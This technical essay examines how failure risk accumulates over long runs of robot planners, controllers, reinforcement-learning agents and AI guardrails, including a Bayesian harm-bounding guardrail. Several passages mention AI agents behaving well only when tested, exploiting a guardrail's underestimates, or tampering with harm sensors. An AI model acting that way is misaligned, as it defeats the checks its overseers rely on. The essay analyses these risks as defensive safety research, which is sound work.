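To find a path, the planner enlarges all the obstacles, computes the best path as if there were no disturbances, and simulates it to estimate the collision probability. If that probability is too high, the planner enlarges the obstacles further, and if it is too low, the planner shrinks them. In the tests, the search took a few thousand simulated runs and roughly five to ten seconds, not counting preparation the planner can do in advance.

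The result is an estimate with a known standard error, not a strict upper bound. In the two-dimensional example, the paths had an average collision probability of 1.01% for a budget of 1%, so a planner that must not exceed its budget has to aim slightly lower. The estimate also depends on the assumed disturbances, so a simulation with too little wind can give a precise but wrong collision probability.

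### Bounds that allow for shared errors

Another way to avoid counting the same collision repeatedly is to subtract the overlap between neighbouring steps. If pₜ is the probability of being in collision at step t, and pₜ₋₁,ₜ is the probability of being in collision at both t−1 and t, then

Pr(any collision) ≤ (sum of all pₜ) − (sum of all pₜ₋₁,ₜ).

This is a simple version of Hunter's inequality. It holds because the right-hand side is the expected number of times the vehicle enters a collision, which can't be lower than the probability of at least one collision. For example, a run that is in collision at steps 5, 6, 7 and 20 has four colliding steps and two neighbouring pairs (5–6 and 6–7), so it has 4 − 2 = 2 separate collisions.

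If the error in the close-pass example stays constant, ten samples give a bound of 10 × 0.2% − 9 × 0.2% = 0.2%, and a thousand samples give the same bound. In reality the error drifts, so the vehicle may cross the obstacle's edge several times, and the bound is somewhat higher.

Patil and Tanaka (2021), in *Upper and Lower Bounds for End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation*, compared Boole's inequality with two versions of Hunter's bound on 100 random paths. Boole's inequality was off by 40.6 percentage points on average, the simple version of Hunter's bound by 10.3, and the full version, which chooses the best pairs to subtract, by 8.6. The simple version took 0.18 seconds per path to calculate, compared with 0.01 for Boole's inequality and 47 for simulation. The simple version also gets worse with finer sampling, but much more slowly than Boole's inequality does.

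*Collision Probabilities for Continuous-Time Systems Without Sampling* (Frey, Steiner and How, 2020) applies the same idea to continuous time. For each short interval, it adds only the probability that the vehicle starts the interval safely and enters a collision before it ends. Across 50 paths planned for a simulated car with a 10% collision budget, the true risk averaged 3.2%. The method's estimates averaged 3.8%, while those from Boole's inequality averaged 52%. On 14% of the paths, however, the method's estimate was more than 5% below the true risk. Its approximations can cause such underestimates, so it suits a planner better than a safety guarantee.

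Patil and Tanaka's 2022 bounds were never too low in their tests. The bounds use a property of Brownian motion, the standard model of continuous random drift: the chance that the drift has reached a given distance at any time so far is exactly twice the chance that it is beyond that distance now. The bounds therefore cover every instant without sampling. An earlier method used the same property and gave an average bound of 1.24 on the 100 paths with a true risk of 0.27. Patil and Tanaka reduced this to 0.93 by treating each segment of the path more exactly, and to 0.55 by also subtracting the overlap between neighbouring segments. The tightest bound is still about twice the true risk, and it applies only to a robot that follows its commands without correcting its course.

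Boole's inequality remains in use despite these alternatives. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) still uses it to divide its budget, and *Distributionally Robust RRT with Risk Allocation* (2022) leaves Hunter's inequality to future work. Boole's inequality requires only one probability per step, so it is easy to build into a planner.

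### What counts as a step for a software agent

The number of steps in a software agent's run also depends on how someone describes the run. The risk estimate and the step count must use the same unit, as in the example of the simulated software company, but that isn't enough. The robot planner does this, and its sum still grows without limit, because each term is the probability of being in a condition that persists from step to step.

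Suppose a programming agent publishes a password by mistake at step 10 and nobody removes it, so the password is exposed at every later step. Adding up the probability that a password is exposed at each step would count this one mistake hundreds of times in a long run. A bound should count separate chances to fail, so the sum should instead use the probability that the agent publishes a password at each step, which counts the mistake once.

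One way to check this is to halve every step and re-estimate the risks. If the risk per step also halves, as it would for random hardware faults, the total stays the same, and its growth over a longer run reflects the extra time in which a failure can happen. If the risk per step hardly changes, the total nearly doubles only because the same run is divided into more steps.

Hunter's inequality is exact for both of the extreme agents from the first section. For the agent that misreads its instructions, the bound over 1,000 steps is 1,000 × 0.001 − 999 × 0.001 = 0.001. For the agent with a hidden defect, neighbouring steps never both fail, so there is nothing to subtract and the bound stays at 1. But the inequality requires the probability that two neighbouring steps both fail. Robot planners calculate this probability from their model of the disturbances. For a software agent, somebody would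 have to estimate it from recorded runs, and an estimate that is too high would make the bound too low.

Dividing a run into fewer, larger steps doesn't avoid the problem. If a whole task counts as one step, the union bound's only term is the task's failure probability, which is what the guarantee was supposed to establish.

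## A controller whose safety limit is discounted

A robot planner can divide its failure budget over a path because the path ends. A controller that keeps liquid in a tank at the right level may run for years without a planned last step, so a fixed budget has to cover an unlimited number of steps. In 2018 Yan and colleagues designed a controller for such systems that limits a discounted sum of violation probabilities. If Vₜ is the event that a monitored quantity is outside its permitted range at step t, the limit is

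Pr(V₀) + γ Pr(V₁) + γ² Pr(V₂) + … ≤ e.

*Stochastic MPC with Dynamic Feedback Gain Selection and Discounted Probabilistic Constraints* (Yan, Goulart and Cannon, 2020) keeps this limit and adds a way to adjust how strongly the controller reacts to deviations.

No controller could meet the limit without the discount, which keeps the sum of failure probabilities finite. The disturbances can be of any size, so even a system exactly on target has some probability of leaving its range at the next step, and the undiscounted sum eventually exceeds any fixed e.

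### How the controller keeps to its limit

The method is a form of model predictive control. The controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first action, measures the result and plans again. For later steps, the calculation uses a simple rule that makes each correction proportional to the deviation, so a formula can cover the rest of the endless run.

Calculating the violation probabilities exactly would take too long, and the engineers may not know the full distribution of the disturbances. Yan and colleagues therefore use Chebyshev's inequality, which needs only averages and variances. If the monitored quantity y has to stay between −1 and 1, then

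Pr(|y| ≥ 1) ≤ E[y²],

where E denotes the expected value. This holds for every distribution but is often very loose. When the limits are three standard deviations from the average, Chebyshev's inequality gives 11%, while the true value for a normal distribution is 0.27%.

A large disturbance can leave the system in a position from which no plan meets the original limit. The controller therefore uses a limit eₜ that changes from step to step, starting with e₀ = e. At each new step, it corrects the unused part of its previous plan for the disturbance it has just measured, then sets the new limit to the discounted sum for the corrected plan. The corrected plan meets this limit, so the controller always has at least one permitted plan, a property called recursive feasibility. Yan and colleagues call the procedure constraint tightening, although it loosens the limit after a large disturbance.

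They prove that the changes in the limit still respect the original e. On average,

γ E[eₜ₊₁] ≤ eₜ − yₜ².

The sum of γ^t eₜ and the discounted values of y² before step t is therefore a supermartingale that starts at e. Its expected value never rises above e, so the expected discounted sum of y² over the whole run is at most e. By Chebyshev's inequality, the discounted sum of the violation probabilities is also at most e.

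Because of the factor γ on the left, the limit's expected value can grow by a factor of up to 1/γ per step, or about tenfold every 22 steps at γ = 0.9. The guarantee covers the discounted sum counted from the first step, and it is far weaker for a sum counted from step 100.

### The simulations

In the 2018 test, γ was 0.9 and e was 3.5. Over 1,000 simulated runs of 100 steps, the discounted sum of violations averaged 0.83. Yan and colleagues attribute the gap between this average and e to Chebyshev's inequality. The 2020 test used a model of two connected tanks, with a decision every 0.05 seconds and a limit of 1.5. The table shows averages over 10,000 runs of 10,000 steps. Cost combines deviations from the target with control effort.

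| Controller | Discounted sum of violations | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed strong reaction | 0.448 | 639.9 |
| Reaction relaxes as fast as the limit allows | 0.914 | 8.4 |
| Reaction chosen for low cost in the near future | 0.769 | 96.2 |

All three controllers stayed well within the limit, and adjusting the reaction made control far more efficient. But the limits of 1.5 and 3.5 don't bound the probability of a violation, because both are above 1 and even a violation that is certain to happen at the first step adds only 1 to the sum. Yan and colleagues counted violations only in the first 150 steps of each 10,000-step run, because later violations add almost nothing to the sum. At 0.05 seconds per step, those 150 steps cover 7.5 seconds of a run lasting more than eight minutes.

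### What the limit permits

Even a smaller limit barely constrains late steps. Suppose γ = 0.95 and e = 0.1, which looks like a 10% failure budget. A violation that is sure to happen at step t adds 0.95^t to the discounted total, so the limit allows one at step 45 or at any single later step. Violations at every step from t on add up to 0.95^t/0.05. A system with no earlier violations can therefore stay outside its range permanently from step 104 on and still meet the limit.

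The limit also allows a constant violation probability of 0.5% per step, since 0.005/0.05 = 0.1. If the steps are independent, the probability of at least one violation within 1,000 steps is then 99.3%.

For a run of T steps, the strongest general upper bound on the probability of a violation is e/γ^(T−1), which has the same growing factor as in Nayebi's shutdown theorem. The bound is 0.16 for 10 steps and 0.96 for 45, and it is vacuous from 46 steps on. Here too, a controller that is safe until the last step can reach the bound.

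Yan and colleagues prove that their 2018 controller gradually turns into the one that would be best without any safety limit, because the discounted constraint "ignores asymptotic behaviour". In their example, the monitored quantity has an upper limit of 1. Under the unconstrained controller, it settles at an average of 0.62 with a standard deviation of 0.40, so in the long run it exceeds the limit at about 17% of steps. The measured sum of 0.83 does not show these late violations, because most of its weight is on the first few dozen steps.

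### When the discounted sum is the real risk

Discounting gives the exact risk if γ reflects a real chance of stopping, so that an outside cause shuts the agent down with probability 1−γ after each step, whatever the agent does. Let fₜ be the probability that the first failure would happen at step t if nobody intervened. With shutdowns, the agent fails there for the first time with probability γ^t fₜ, and therefore

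Pr(failure before shutdown) = f₀ + γf₁ + γ²f₂ + … .

This holds however the failures depend on one another. *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) uses the same method for a desirable event, reaching a target before a random time.

The tank controller's limit counts repeated violations, so it bounds the expected number of violations before shutdown as well as the probability of at least one. For an agent with a constant hazard of 0.5% and γ = 0.95, the exact probability of failing before shutdown is 9.1%, slightly below the discounted sum of 10%.

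Whether the discounted figure is honest thus depends on what γ represents:

- **Termination:** If engines wear out or operators end jobs at random, γ can come from records of how long runs last.
- **Replacement:** The sum gives the risk from one machine before its replacement. An owner who replaces it with another of the same kind takes on the same risk again. With ten machines in succession, each with a 10% risk, the chance of at least one failure is 65%.
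- **Loss of relevance:** A leaked business plan does no harm once the plan is public. If it has a 5% chance of becoming public each month, a discount of 0.95 per month is appropriate for leaks.

Dewanto and Gallagher also mention the time value of money, which can justify discounting a loss the owner can pay for. An injury in the tenth year is as serious as one in the first, so neither interest rates nor impatience justifies discounting it.

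A realistic γ also depends on the length of a step. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (2026) uses γ = exp(−λΔt), where λ is a discount rate per unit of time and Δt is the length of a step. For the tanks, γ = 0.9 with steps of 0.05 seconds means the average run lasts half a second. If operators stop the plant about once a day, γ should be about 0.9999994. To meet the limit of 1.5, the violation probability would then have to average less than one in a million per step, which may be impossible with large disturbances.

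Late steps matter more when the shutdown rate is uncertain. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) shows that averaging over possible rates turns exponential discounting into hyperbolic discounting, which falls much more slowly. Suppose the rate follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 5% per step, so it may well be close to zero. The weight of step t is then 20/(20+t). At step 104 this is 16%, compared with 0.5% for a known rate of 5%. These weights add up to infinity, so a union bound over a constant risk is vacuous again. For the agent with a hazard of 0.5%, the actual chance of failing before shutdown rises from about 9% to about 20%.

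Many designers discount only to make the calculation converge. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) introduces a discount factor γ for this purpose and then interprets it as the probability that the episode continues at each step. If episodes don't actually end with probability 1 − γ at each step, the result depends on the designer's choice of γ. Omidi, Petrik and colleagues found in *Probabilistic Safety Guarantee for Stochastic Control Systems Using Average Reward MDPs* (2025) that the region a discounted method classifies as safe changes with the discount factor.

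Their own method needs no discount. The agent earns one point per step while it is safe, and after any violation it stays unsafe forever. Its expected score per step over an endless run therefore equals the probability that it never violates the constraint. They tested the method on a pendulum and a simple moving object, with random disturbances cut off at a fixed size. If every step carried at least some minimum risk, as it does in the tank problem, the probability of staying safe forever would be zero for every controller.

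### Renewing the limit

One way to protect late steps is to apply the limit afresh at every step. Let Dₜ be the expected discounted number of violations from step t on, given what has happened so far, and suppose the controller keeps every Dₜ at or below e. The probability of a violation at step t is the expected value of Dₜ − γDₜ₊₁. Adding this up over T steps gives

Pr(any violation in T steps) ≤ e + (1−γ)e(T−1).

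The bound now grows linearly with T instead of exponentially. For γ = 0.95 and e = 0.1, each extra step adds 0.005, and the bound stays below 1 for 180 steps, four times as long as before. A constant risk of 0.5% per step still meets the renewed limit, so no proof could show that the expected number of violations grows more slowly.

The renewed limit is also harder to meet. After a large enough disturbance, every available plan may exceed e, which is why Yan and colleagues let their limit change. Renewal works if the disturbances have a known maximum size, or if the system has a safe fallback for when no plan meets the limit.

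### A budget that covers an endless run

The other option is to leave the sum undiscounted and shrink the permitted risk over time. If steps are numbered from 1, the designer can allow a violation probability of 6δ/(π²t²) at step t. The series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, so the allowances add up to δ. By the union bound, the probability of any violation in an endless run is then at most δ, with no assumption about shutdown.

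The table shows what this requires for δ = 5%, with safety margins in standard deviations.

| Step | Permitted risk | Margin, normal distribution | Margin, Chebyshev's inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 1.9 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 3 in a million | 4.5 | 574 |
| 1,000 | 3 in 100 million | 5.4 | 5,736 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in 100 trillion | 7.5 | 5.7 million |

If the errors are normally distributed, the margin grows so slowly that the budget looks workable. The robot planner's equal split of 5% over 1,000 steps already needed a margin of 3.89 standard deviations. But nobody can check by experiment that a normal distribution describes events with a probability of 3 in 100 trillion. If only the variance is known, as in the tank controller, the margin grows in proportion to t and soon exceeds the permitted range.

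The scheme also fails if some risk cannot be removed. If the disturbance at each step has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a violation whatever the controller does, the controller cannot stay within the budget from step 175 on. A software agent whose error rate levels off above zero will also eventually exceed its budget. Using a different series for the per-step limits can only postpone the problem.

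The budget is much more practical when the "failures" are misleading statistical estimates. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) train robots through a series of updates, each based on simulated episodes. If each update's estimates are misleading with probability at most q, their guarantee for K updates holds with probability at least 1−Kq. As with Adalat and colleagues' certificates, the required number of episodes grows only logarithmically in 1/q. At the thousandth update, the endless budget therefore needs at most two thirds more episodes than an equal split of 5% over 1,000 updates.

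### Discounted costs in reinforcement learning

Safe reinforcement learning usually gives the agent a cost as well as a reward. Training maximises the discounted reward while keeping the expected discounted cost below a limit. When the cost is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, this limit is the same kind as the tank controller's.

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, use a limit χ on the probability of failure in an episode. A neural network, the safety critic, deliberately overestimates the danger of each action, and the agent looks for another action when the estimate is too high. Their theorem states that after each update, with high probability,

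failure probability ≤ χ + ζ − Δ/(1−γ) + √(2κ) γa/(1−γ)².

Here ζ is the sampling error and Δ is the critic's average overestimate. The last term accounts for the change in behaviour. In that term, κ limits how far one update can move the policy, and a is the largest average effect of the new policy's choice of action on the expected failures. At γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.01, the term is less than 1 only if a is below about 0.0007. A sufficiently pessimistic critic can offset this term.

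Bharadhwaj and colleagues define the failure probability without a discount, but their step from the old policy to the new one uses discounted state visits, so it is valid for a discounted sum of failures. Because an episode ends at the first failure, this sum equals the probability of failing before a random shutdown. Their experiments used episodes of 500 steps and a safety limit of χ = 0.03. With γ = 0.99, a policy that always fails at step 349 would meet that limit if it were applied to the discounted sum.

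In simulations with robot arms, a walking robot and navigation tasks, the method reduced catastrophic failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. Even with χ = 0, failures occurred early in training because the critic was not yet accurate. Another theorem in the paper lets the limit shrink in proportion to 1/√t, so that the total number of failures grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of training steps. Ten times as much training then allows about three times as many failures, so failures become rarer, but the theorem sets no fixed limit on their total.

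Mestres and colleagues want a robot to stay safe throughout an episode of T steps with probability at least 1−δ, so they limit the discounted sum of violation probabilities to δ/T times the sum of the discount weights. The union bound gives exactly this guarantee when there is no discount, but with a discount factor γ, their bound on the probability of any violation rises to δ times the average of 1, 1/γ, 1/γ², ..., 1/γ^(T−1).

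For short episodes this factor is close to 1, but the paper's experiments use long ones. A humanoid robot makes 50 decisions per second for 10 seconds. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.1, the factor is about 30, so the bound is 3. For a drone with 100 decisions per second and δ = 0.05, the factor is about 2,300 and the bound is about 115. Both bounds exceed 1, so they are vacuous. A better proof would not help, because the humanoid's discounted limit allows a controller that is certain to commit a violation 7.8 seconds into the episode.

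The robots were much safer than guaranteed, as Mestres and colleagues acknowledge. In simulation, the humanoid learned to walk, squat and crawl with far fewer unsafe episodes than under ordinary training, and the real drone avoided approaching obstacles. They discount because training works better that way. A cost based directly on whether the whole episode was safe tended to stall learning, possibly because it gives the agent so little feedback.

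A plausible reason for the good results is that a walking robot does much the same thing at every step, so its risk isn't concentrated at the end. If the violation probability never rises during the episode, the early steps, which have the most weight, are at least as risky as later ones. The discounted limit then implies that the undiscounted sum is at most δ, and the factor of 30 no longer applies. Testers can check this condition by comparing violation rates early and late in the episode.

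Designers can also correct the limit. Mestres and colleagues propose dividing the permitted cost by the extra factor, which makes the limit 30 times stricter for the humanoid. Alternatively, designers can discount only the reward. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this over a fixed number of steps, so a violation at the last step counts as much as one at the first. According to *ProSh* (2025), designers often choose a higher discount factor for costs than for rewards. With two different factors, however, the best policy may have to depend on what has already happened in the run, because the balance between reward and cost changes from step to step.

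## A Bayesian estimate of harm used to block actions

Bharadhwaj and colleagues' safety critic rejects actions whose estimated danger is too high. This protects people only if the estimates aren't too low, and a long run requires thousands of estimates. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives an estimate that, with high probability, is not too low at any step, however long the run lasts. The guarantee therefore needs no union bound over time for errors in what the system has learned, but the small risk of each permitted action still adds up.

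The estimate is meant for a guardrail, a program that checks each action just before the agent carries it out. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio argues that testing before release can't replace such a check. Tests cover only special cases, conditions in use may differ, and an AI system might recognise a test and behave well during it.

### A committee of theories

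The system holds a list of theories. Each theory gives a probability to each possible next observation, and a probability that a proposed action causes harm. Harm can be any yes-or-no event that the designers specify. Every theory starts with a prior weight, and the weights add up to 1. After each observation, the system multiplies each theory's weight by the probability it gave to that observation, then rescales the weights to add up to 1 again. The results are the posterior weights.

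Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. Suppose theories with a combined weight of 95% give an action no chance of causing harm, while a theory with a weight of 5% gives it a 50% chance. The weighted average is 2.5%, which is far too low if the 5% theory is right. The guardrail instead uses the highest estimate among the theories that are still plausible. Taking the highest estimate among all the theories would always be safe, but one absurd theory could then block everything.

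The proofs assume that the list of theories is countable, meaning that the theories can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. They also assume that the list includes the true theory, the one that generates the observations, with a prior weight above zero. The other theories may be badly wrong, but this one must be exactly right, whereas the simulation lemma allowed a single model to be slightly wrong everywhere.

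The simpler of the two main results assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution and that no two theories are identical. The true theory's posterior weight then tends to 1, so from some step N on it has the largest weight. The guardrail picks the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and harm probability. From step N on, the chosen theory's product is at least as large as the true theory's, and its weight is no larger, so its harm probability is at least as high. The theorem gives no bound on N, and a run might end before step N.

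### One guarantee for every step

An agent's observations are rarely independent, because they depend on what it has done before. To handle this case, Bengio and colleagues track the posterior weight of the true theory. Unlucky observations can lower this weight, but it is unlikely ever to fall very far.

Let w be the true theory's current weight and p(z) the probability it gives to the next observation z. Let m(z) be the average probability that all the theories give to z, weighted by their posteriors. By Bayes' rule, the true theory's weight after observing z is w·p(z)/m(z), so the inverse of the weight changes from 1/w to m(z)/(w·p(z)). Since z occurs with probability p(z), the expected value of the new inverse is

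Σ p(z) · m(z)/(w·p(z)) = (1/w) · Σ m(z) ≤ 1/w,

where the sums run over all observations that the true theory considers possible. The p(z) cancel, and the m(z) add up to at most 1. The inverse weight is therefore a supermartingale.

For example, suppose two theories about a fair coin each start with a weight of one half. The true theory gives heads a probability of 50%, and the false one gives it 90%. After heads, the true theory's weight falls to 0.357 and its inverse rises from 2 to 2.8. After tails, the weight rises to 0.833 and the inverse falls to 1.2. The average of 2.8 and 1.2 is 2, the same as before the toss.

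Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, applies to any supermartingale that is never negative. If the supermartingale starts at W₀, the probability that it ever reaches a level λ is at most W₀/λ. Bengio and colleagues explain this with a share price that never rises in expectation. An investor could buy at W₀ and sell if the price reached λ. If the probability of reaching λ were above W₀/λ, the investor would profit on average, which is impossible with such a price.

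If the true theory has prior weight p₀, the inverse of its weight starts at 1/p₀. Setting λ to 1/(δp₀) makes the probability that this inverse ever reaches λ at most δ. So with probability at least 1−δ, the true theory's weight never falls below δp₀, even in an endless run. For example, with a prior weight of 1% and δ = 5%, the weight stays above 0.05% with probability at least 95%.

Ville's inequality bounds the probability of a failure anywhere in the run by δ. A union bound would be much looser, because it applies the same argument to each step separately and adds up the results, which gives 10,000δ over 10,000 steps. To keep the total at 5%, the designer would have to lower the limit on the weight by a factor of 10,000.

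The guardrail uses this to shortlist theories. It ranks them by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and the theories above it. This keeps every theory with a weight of α or more. If α is below δp₀, then with probability at least 1−δ the true theory stays on the shortlist at every step. As long as it does, the highest harm probability given by any shortlisted theory is at least as high as the true one.

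This holds for every possible action at once, so an agent can't defeat the guardrail by searching for actions whose danger the guardrail underestimates. Bengio and colleagues show that δ can't be improved in general by constructing an example in which, with probability δ, the first observation reduces the true theory's weight to about δp₀ and no later observation restores it.

Choosing α requires some idea of the true theory's prior weight. With a million equally weighted theories and δ = 5%, α must be below one in 20 million. With infinitely many theories, the prior weights have to shrink towards zero, so no fixed α gives a guarantee for every theory that might be true.

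### What still adds up

Suppose the guardrail permits an action only if every theory on the shortlist gives it a harm probability of at most c. While the true theory is on the shortlist, each permitted action really does have a harm probability of at most c, given everything the system has observed so far. Over T actions these risks add up to at most Tc. The chance that the true theory ever drops off the shortlist is at most δ, and it counts only once:

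Pr(any harm in T steps) ≤ Tc + δ.

The table uses c = 0.0001 and δ = 0.01. For comparison, the last column shows what the bound would be if δ also had to be added at every step.

| Steps (T) | δ counted once | δ counted at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.011 | 0.101 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 10.1 |
| 9,900 | 1 | 100 |

The bound becomes vacuous at 9,900 steps instead of 100. A failure budget of 5% allows 400 steps. Because c limits the hazard, the product formula also applies and gives a bound of 1 − (1−c)^T + δ, which is 0.64 at 9,900 steps and reaches 1 at about 46,000.

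The total risk does grow over a long run, because a guardrail with this threshold would never block an agent whose actions each carry an independent risk of exactly 0.01%. An agent trained to earn reward may well choose actions with risk close to the threshold if riskier actions earn more.

A running total would use the risk budget better than a fixed threshold. The guardrail could add up the estimates for the actions it permits and stop the agent once the total reaches a limit B. The probability of any harm is then at most B + δ, whatever the length of the run. With B = 0.04 and a typical estimate of 0.00001, the agent could take 4,000 steps instead of 400. As in the racing driver example, more of the risk is allocated to some steps than others, but the guardrail doesn't need to know in advance which steps will be risky. The total would also grow more slowly if the hazard fell during the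 run, because each estimate takes account of what has happened so far.

Designers could also define harm as any harmful event during the rest of the run. The theorem allows this, and a single check at the start would limit the risk of the whole run to c + δ. But every theory would then have to predict the entire run, including the agent's later choices and which of them the guardrail would block.

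### Slot machines that explode

Bengio and colleagues tested guardrails on ten simulated slot machines. Each machine can have any of ten features, and a hidden list specifies which features count toward the payout. A machine's average payout is the number of listed features it has, and individual payouts vary randomly around that average. The agent knows each machine's features but has to work out the list from the payouts, starting with equal weight on all 1,024 possible lists.

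A machine explodes and ends the episode if its payout exceeds a limit roughly equal to the best machine's average payout. The most profitable machine may therefore explode about half the time. This imitates situations where profit conflicts with safety. An episode lasts at most 25 steps, and each guardrail was tested on 10,000 episodes at several thresholds.

One guardrail "cheated" by using the true harm probabilities, so it had no model error. With low thresholds it prevented nearly all explosions, but with a threshold of 0.1 the agent often died. Bengio and colleagues note that 25 actions with a harm probability of 0.1 each give a 93% chance of death. Better knowledge of the world can't reduce this figure, because the threshold permits actions this risky.

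The performance of the guardrail with the shortlist depended strongly on α. With α close to 0, it kept so many theories that it rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. With intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that averages over all the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

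The theorem probably gives no guarantee at these intermediate settings. With 1,024 equally weighted theories, it gives none once α exceeds about 0.001. In a separate test, the shortlist's estimates were at least as high as the true harm probability much more often than the theorem guarantees. But for actions with a true harm probability of 50%, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low. The high overall rate came from less dangerous actions, where an underestimate would have mattered less.

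The excessive caution at low α may be hard to avoid. If a harmless action causes disaster once in 10,000 uses under a false theory, it takes about 46,000 uses without a disaster to reduce that theory's weight relative to the true one by a factor of 100. The system gathers no such evidence if the guardrail blocks the action. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor could demonstrate safe behaviour, which would provide evidence without dangerous experiments.

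### Assumptions the guardrail cannot check

The main objection is that the guarantee requires the true theory to be on the list, and the calculation cannot confirm that it is. Bengio and colleagues use an example like this one to show what can happen when it is not. A coin is fair, but the only theories with any weight put the probability of heads at 90% or 10%. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 90% theory by nine, and each tail divides them by nine. The difference between the number of heads and tails keeps reaching new extremes in both directions, so the system keeps switching from near certainty in one theory to near certainty in the other. If under one theory a dangerous action counts as safe, the guardrail may permit it whenever that theory is the more probable one.

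When observations are independent, the posterior can still concentrate on the theories closest to the truth. This helps with ordinary predictions, but a theory that predicts everyday events best may be wrong about a rare disaster.

In a forum post also titled *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, one of the paper's co-authors anticipates the objection that obtaining such a Bayesian system is the hard part, and agrees with it. The co-author describes the goal as "a safety case involving proofs", not a formal proof of safety. Bengio replies, more optimistically, that neural networks can approximate the posterior more closely as computing power grows, so the safety bounds could improve as AI systems become more powerful. He seems right that the approximation would improve, but more computing power doesn't add a theory that is missing from the list.

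The approximation also makes errors add up over time again. If a neural network underestimates the harm probability by up to η per action, the bound becomes T(c + η) + δ. If η equals c, the guarantee covers about half as many steps. The agent may also find the actions where the network is most wrong, as a planner exploits errors in a learned model. Bengio and colleagues list both problems as open.

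The shortlist helps against one kind of deception, in which an agent tampers with the sensors that record harm. Suppose one theory predicts actual harm and another predicts only recorded harm. Both fit the data equally well while the sensors work, so with a small enough α both are likely to stay on the shortlist. If the theory of actual harm counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt. But after a successful attempt, the recorded data would favour the theory that predicts only recorded harm.

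### Whether later versions cover a whole run

Bengio now leads research at LawZero, a nonprofit that develops what it calls Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes Scientist AI's central component, a neural network that learns to estimate the posterior probability of statements from a fixed dataset. Training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers, which should keep it from developing goals of its own. A guardrail uses the predictor's harm estimates to release or block each answer.

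This guardrail limits how much giving an answer can raise the log-odds of harm compared with withholding it, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1−p)). The paper sets a separate limit for the whole deployment. Keeping each answer within its limit does not guarantee that the deployment stays within its own, because many acceptable answers "could in principle compose into a larger trajectory-level effect". Bengio and colleagues say that developers must check or assume that each deployment meets its limit, and they leave cumulative risk budgets to future work.

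The accumulation can be worse when the limit on each answer is set in log-odds, even if the limit is small. Suppose that the probability of harm is 0.01% if the system answers nothing, that each answer raises the log-odds by the maximum allowed, 0.01, and that these increases add up. Each answer then multiplies the odds of harm by about 1.01. After 100 answers the probability is still only 0.03%, but after 1,000 it is 69%.

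The paper's main theorem does concern whole runs, but it bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose use behind the guardrail would exceed the whole-run limit. The bound is C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training loss, and C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly compute either number in practice. R also depends on the length of the run. If a deployment is so long that even a perfect predictor would exceed the limit, nearly perfect ones will probably exceed it too, and the bound provides little assurance.

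They argue that R is tiny for harms that require many coordinated errors. In their example, a mental-health chatbot seriously harms 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approves 100 critical messages to each of them. If 1% of predictors make any given error and the errors are independent, only a fraction of 10^(−20,000) make all 10,000 errors. A longer run makes this harm less likely because every error has to occur. If one wrong approval were enough, the union bound over the same 10,000 messages would be 100. If a single flaw, such as underestimating harm in every long conversation, caused all the errors, the fraction would be 1%. They call the 1% illustrative, and their theorem does not assume independence.

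The 2026 guarantee is also weaker than the earlier one because it measures harm by the posterior, whereas the shortlist bounds harm under the true theory. If the dataset contains no evidence of a danger, even a perfect predictor may miss it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions and does not cover honest one-off mistakes or larger agents built on the predictor. The whole-run bound therefore remains an assumption for an agent that acts thousands of times.

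*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an agent that hands control to a trusted mentor when its uncertainty suggests that pursuing its objective is risky, instead of applying a threshold to each action. The paper proves that the agent's own policy doesn't trigger any event with a simple enough description until a mentor has triggered it. This guarantee doesn't weaken just because the run is longer, but it stops covering a particular disaster once a mentor has caused it, and the chance of that still adds up over all the steps the mentors take. The agent also relies on a universal prior over possible environments, and the paper leaves computable approximations to future work.

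## Language-model agents on very long tasks

Researchers can use recorded runs of language-model agents to check whether failures over a long task add up as the formulas predict. Most of these runs are scored only on whether the agent completed its task. A task failure rate can't serve as the ε of a safety guarantee, because an agent can fail at a task without harming anyone and can cause harm on the way to a correct result. The records still show how an agent's errors depend on one another and how often it recovers, which largely determines how loose a union bound is.

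### Time horizons and half-lives

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on software and research tasks and then runs agents on the same tasks. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which its fitted success rate is 50%. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reports that the leading models in METR's 2025 study completed nearly all tasks that take people less than about four minutes and fewer than 10% of those that take more than about four hours. The horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent pace of one doubling about every six months.

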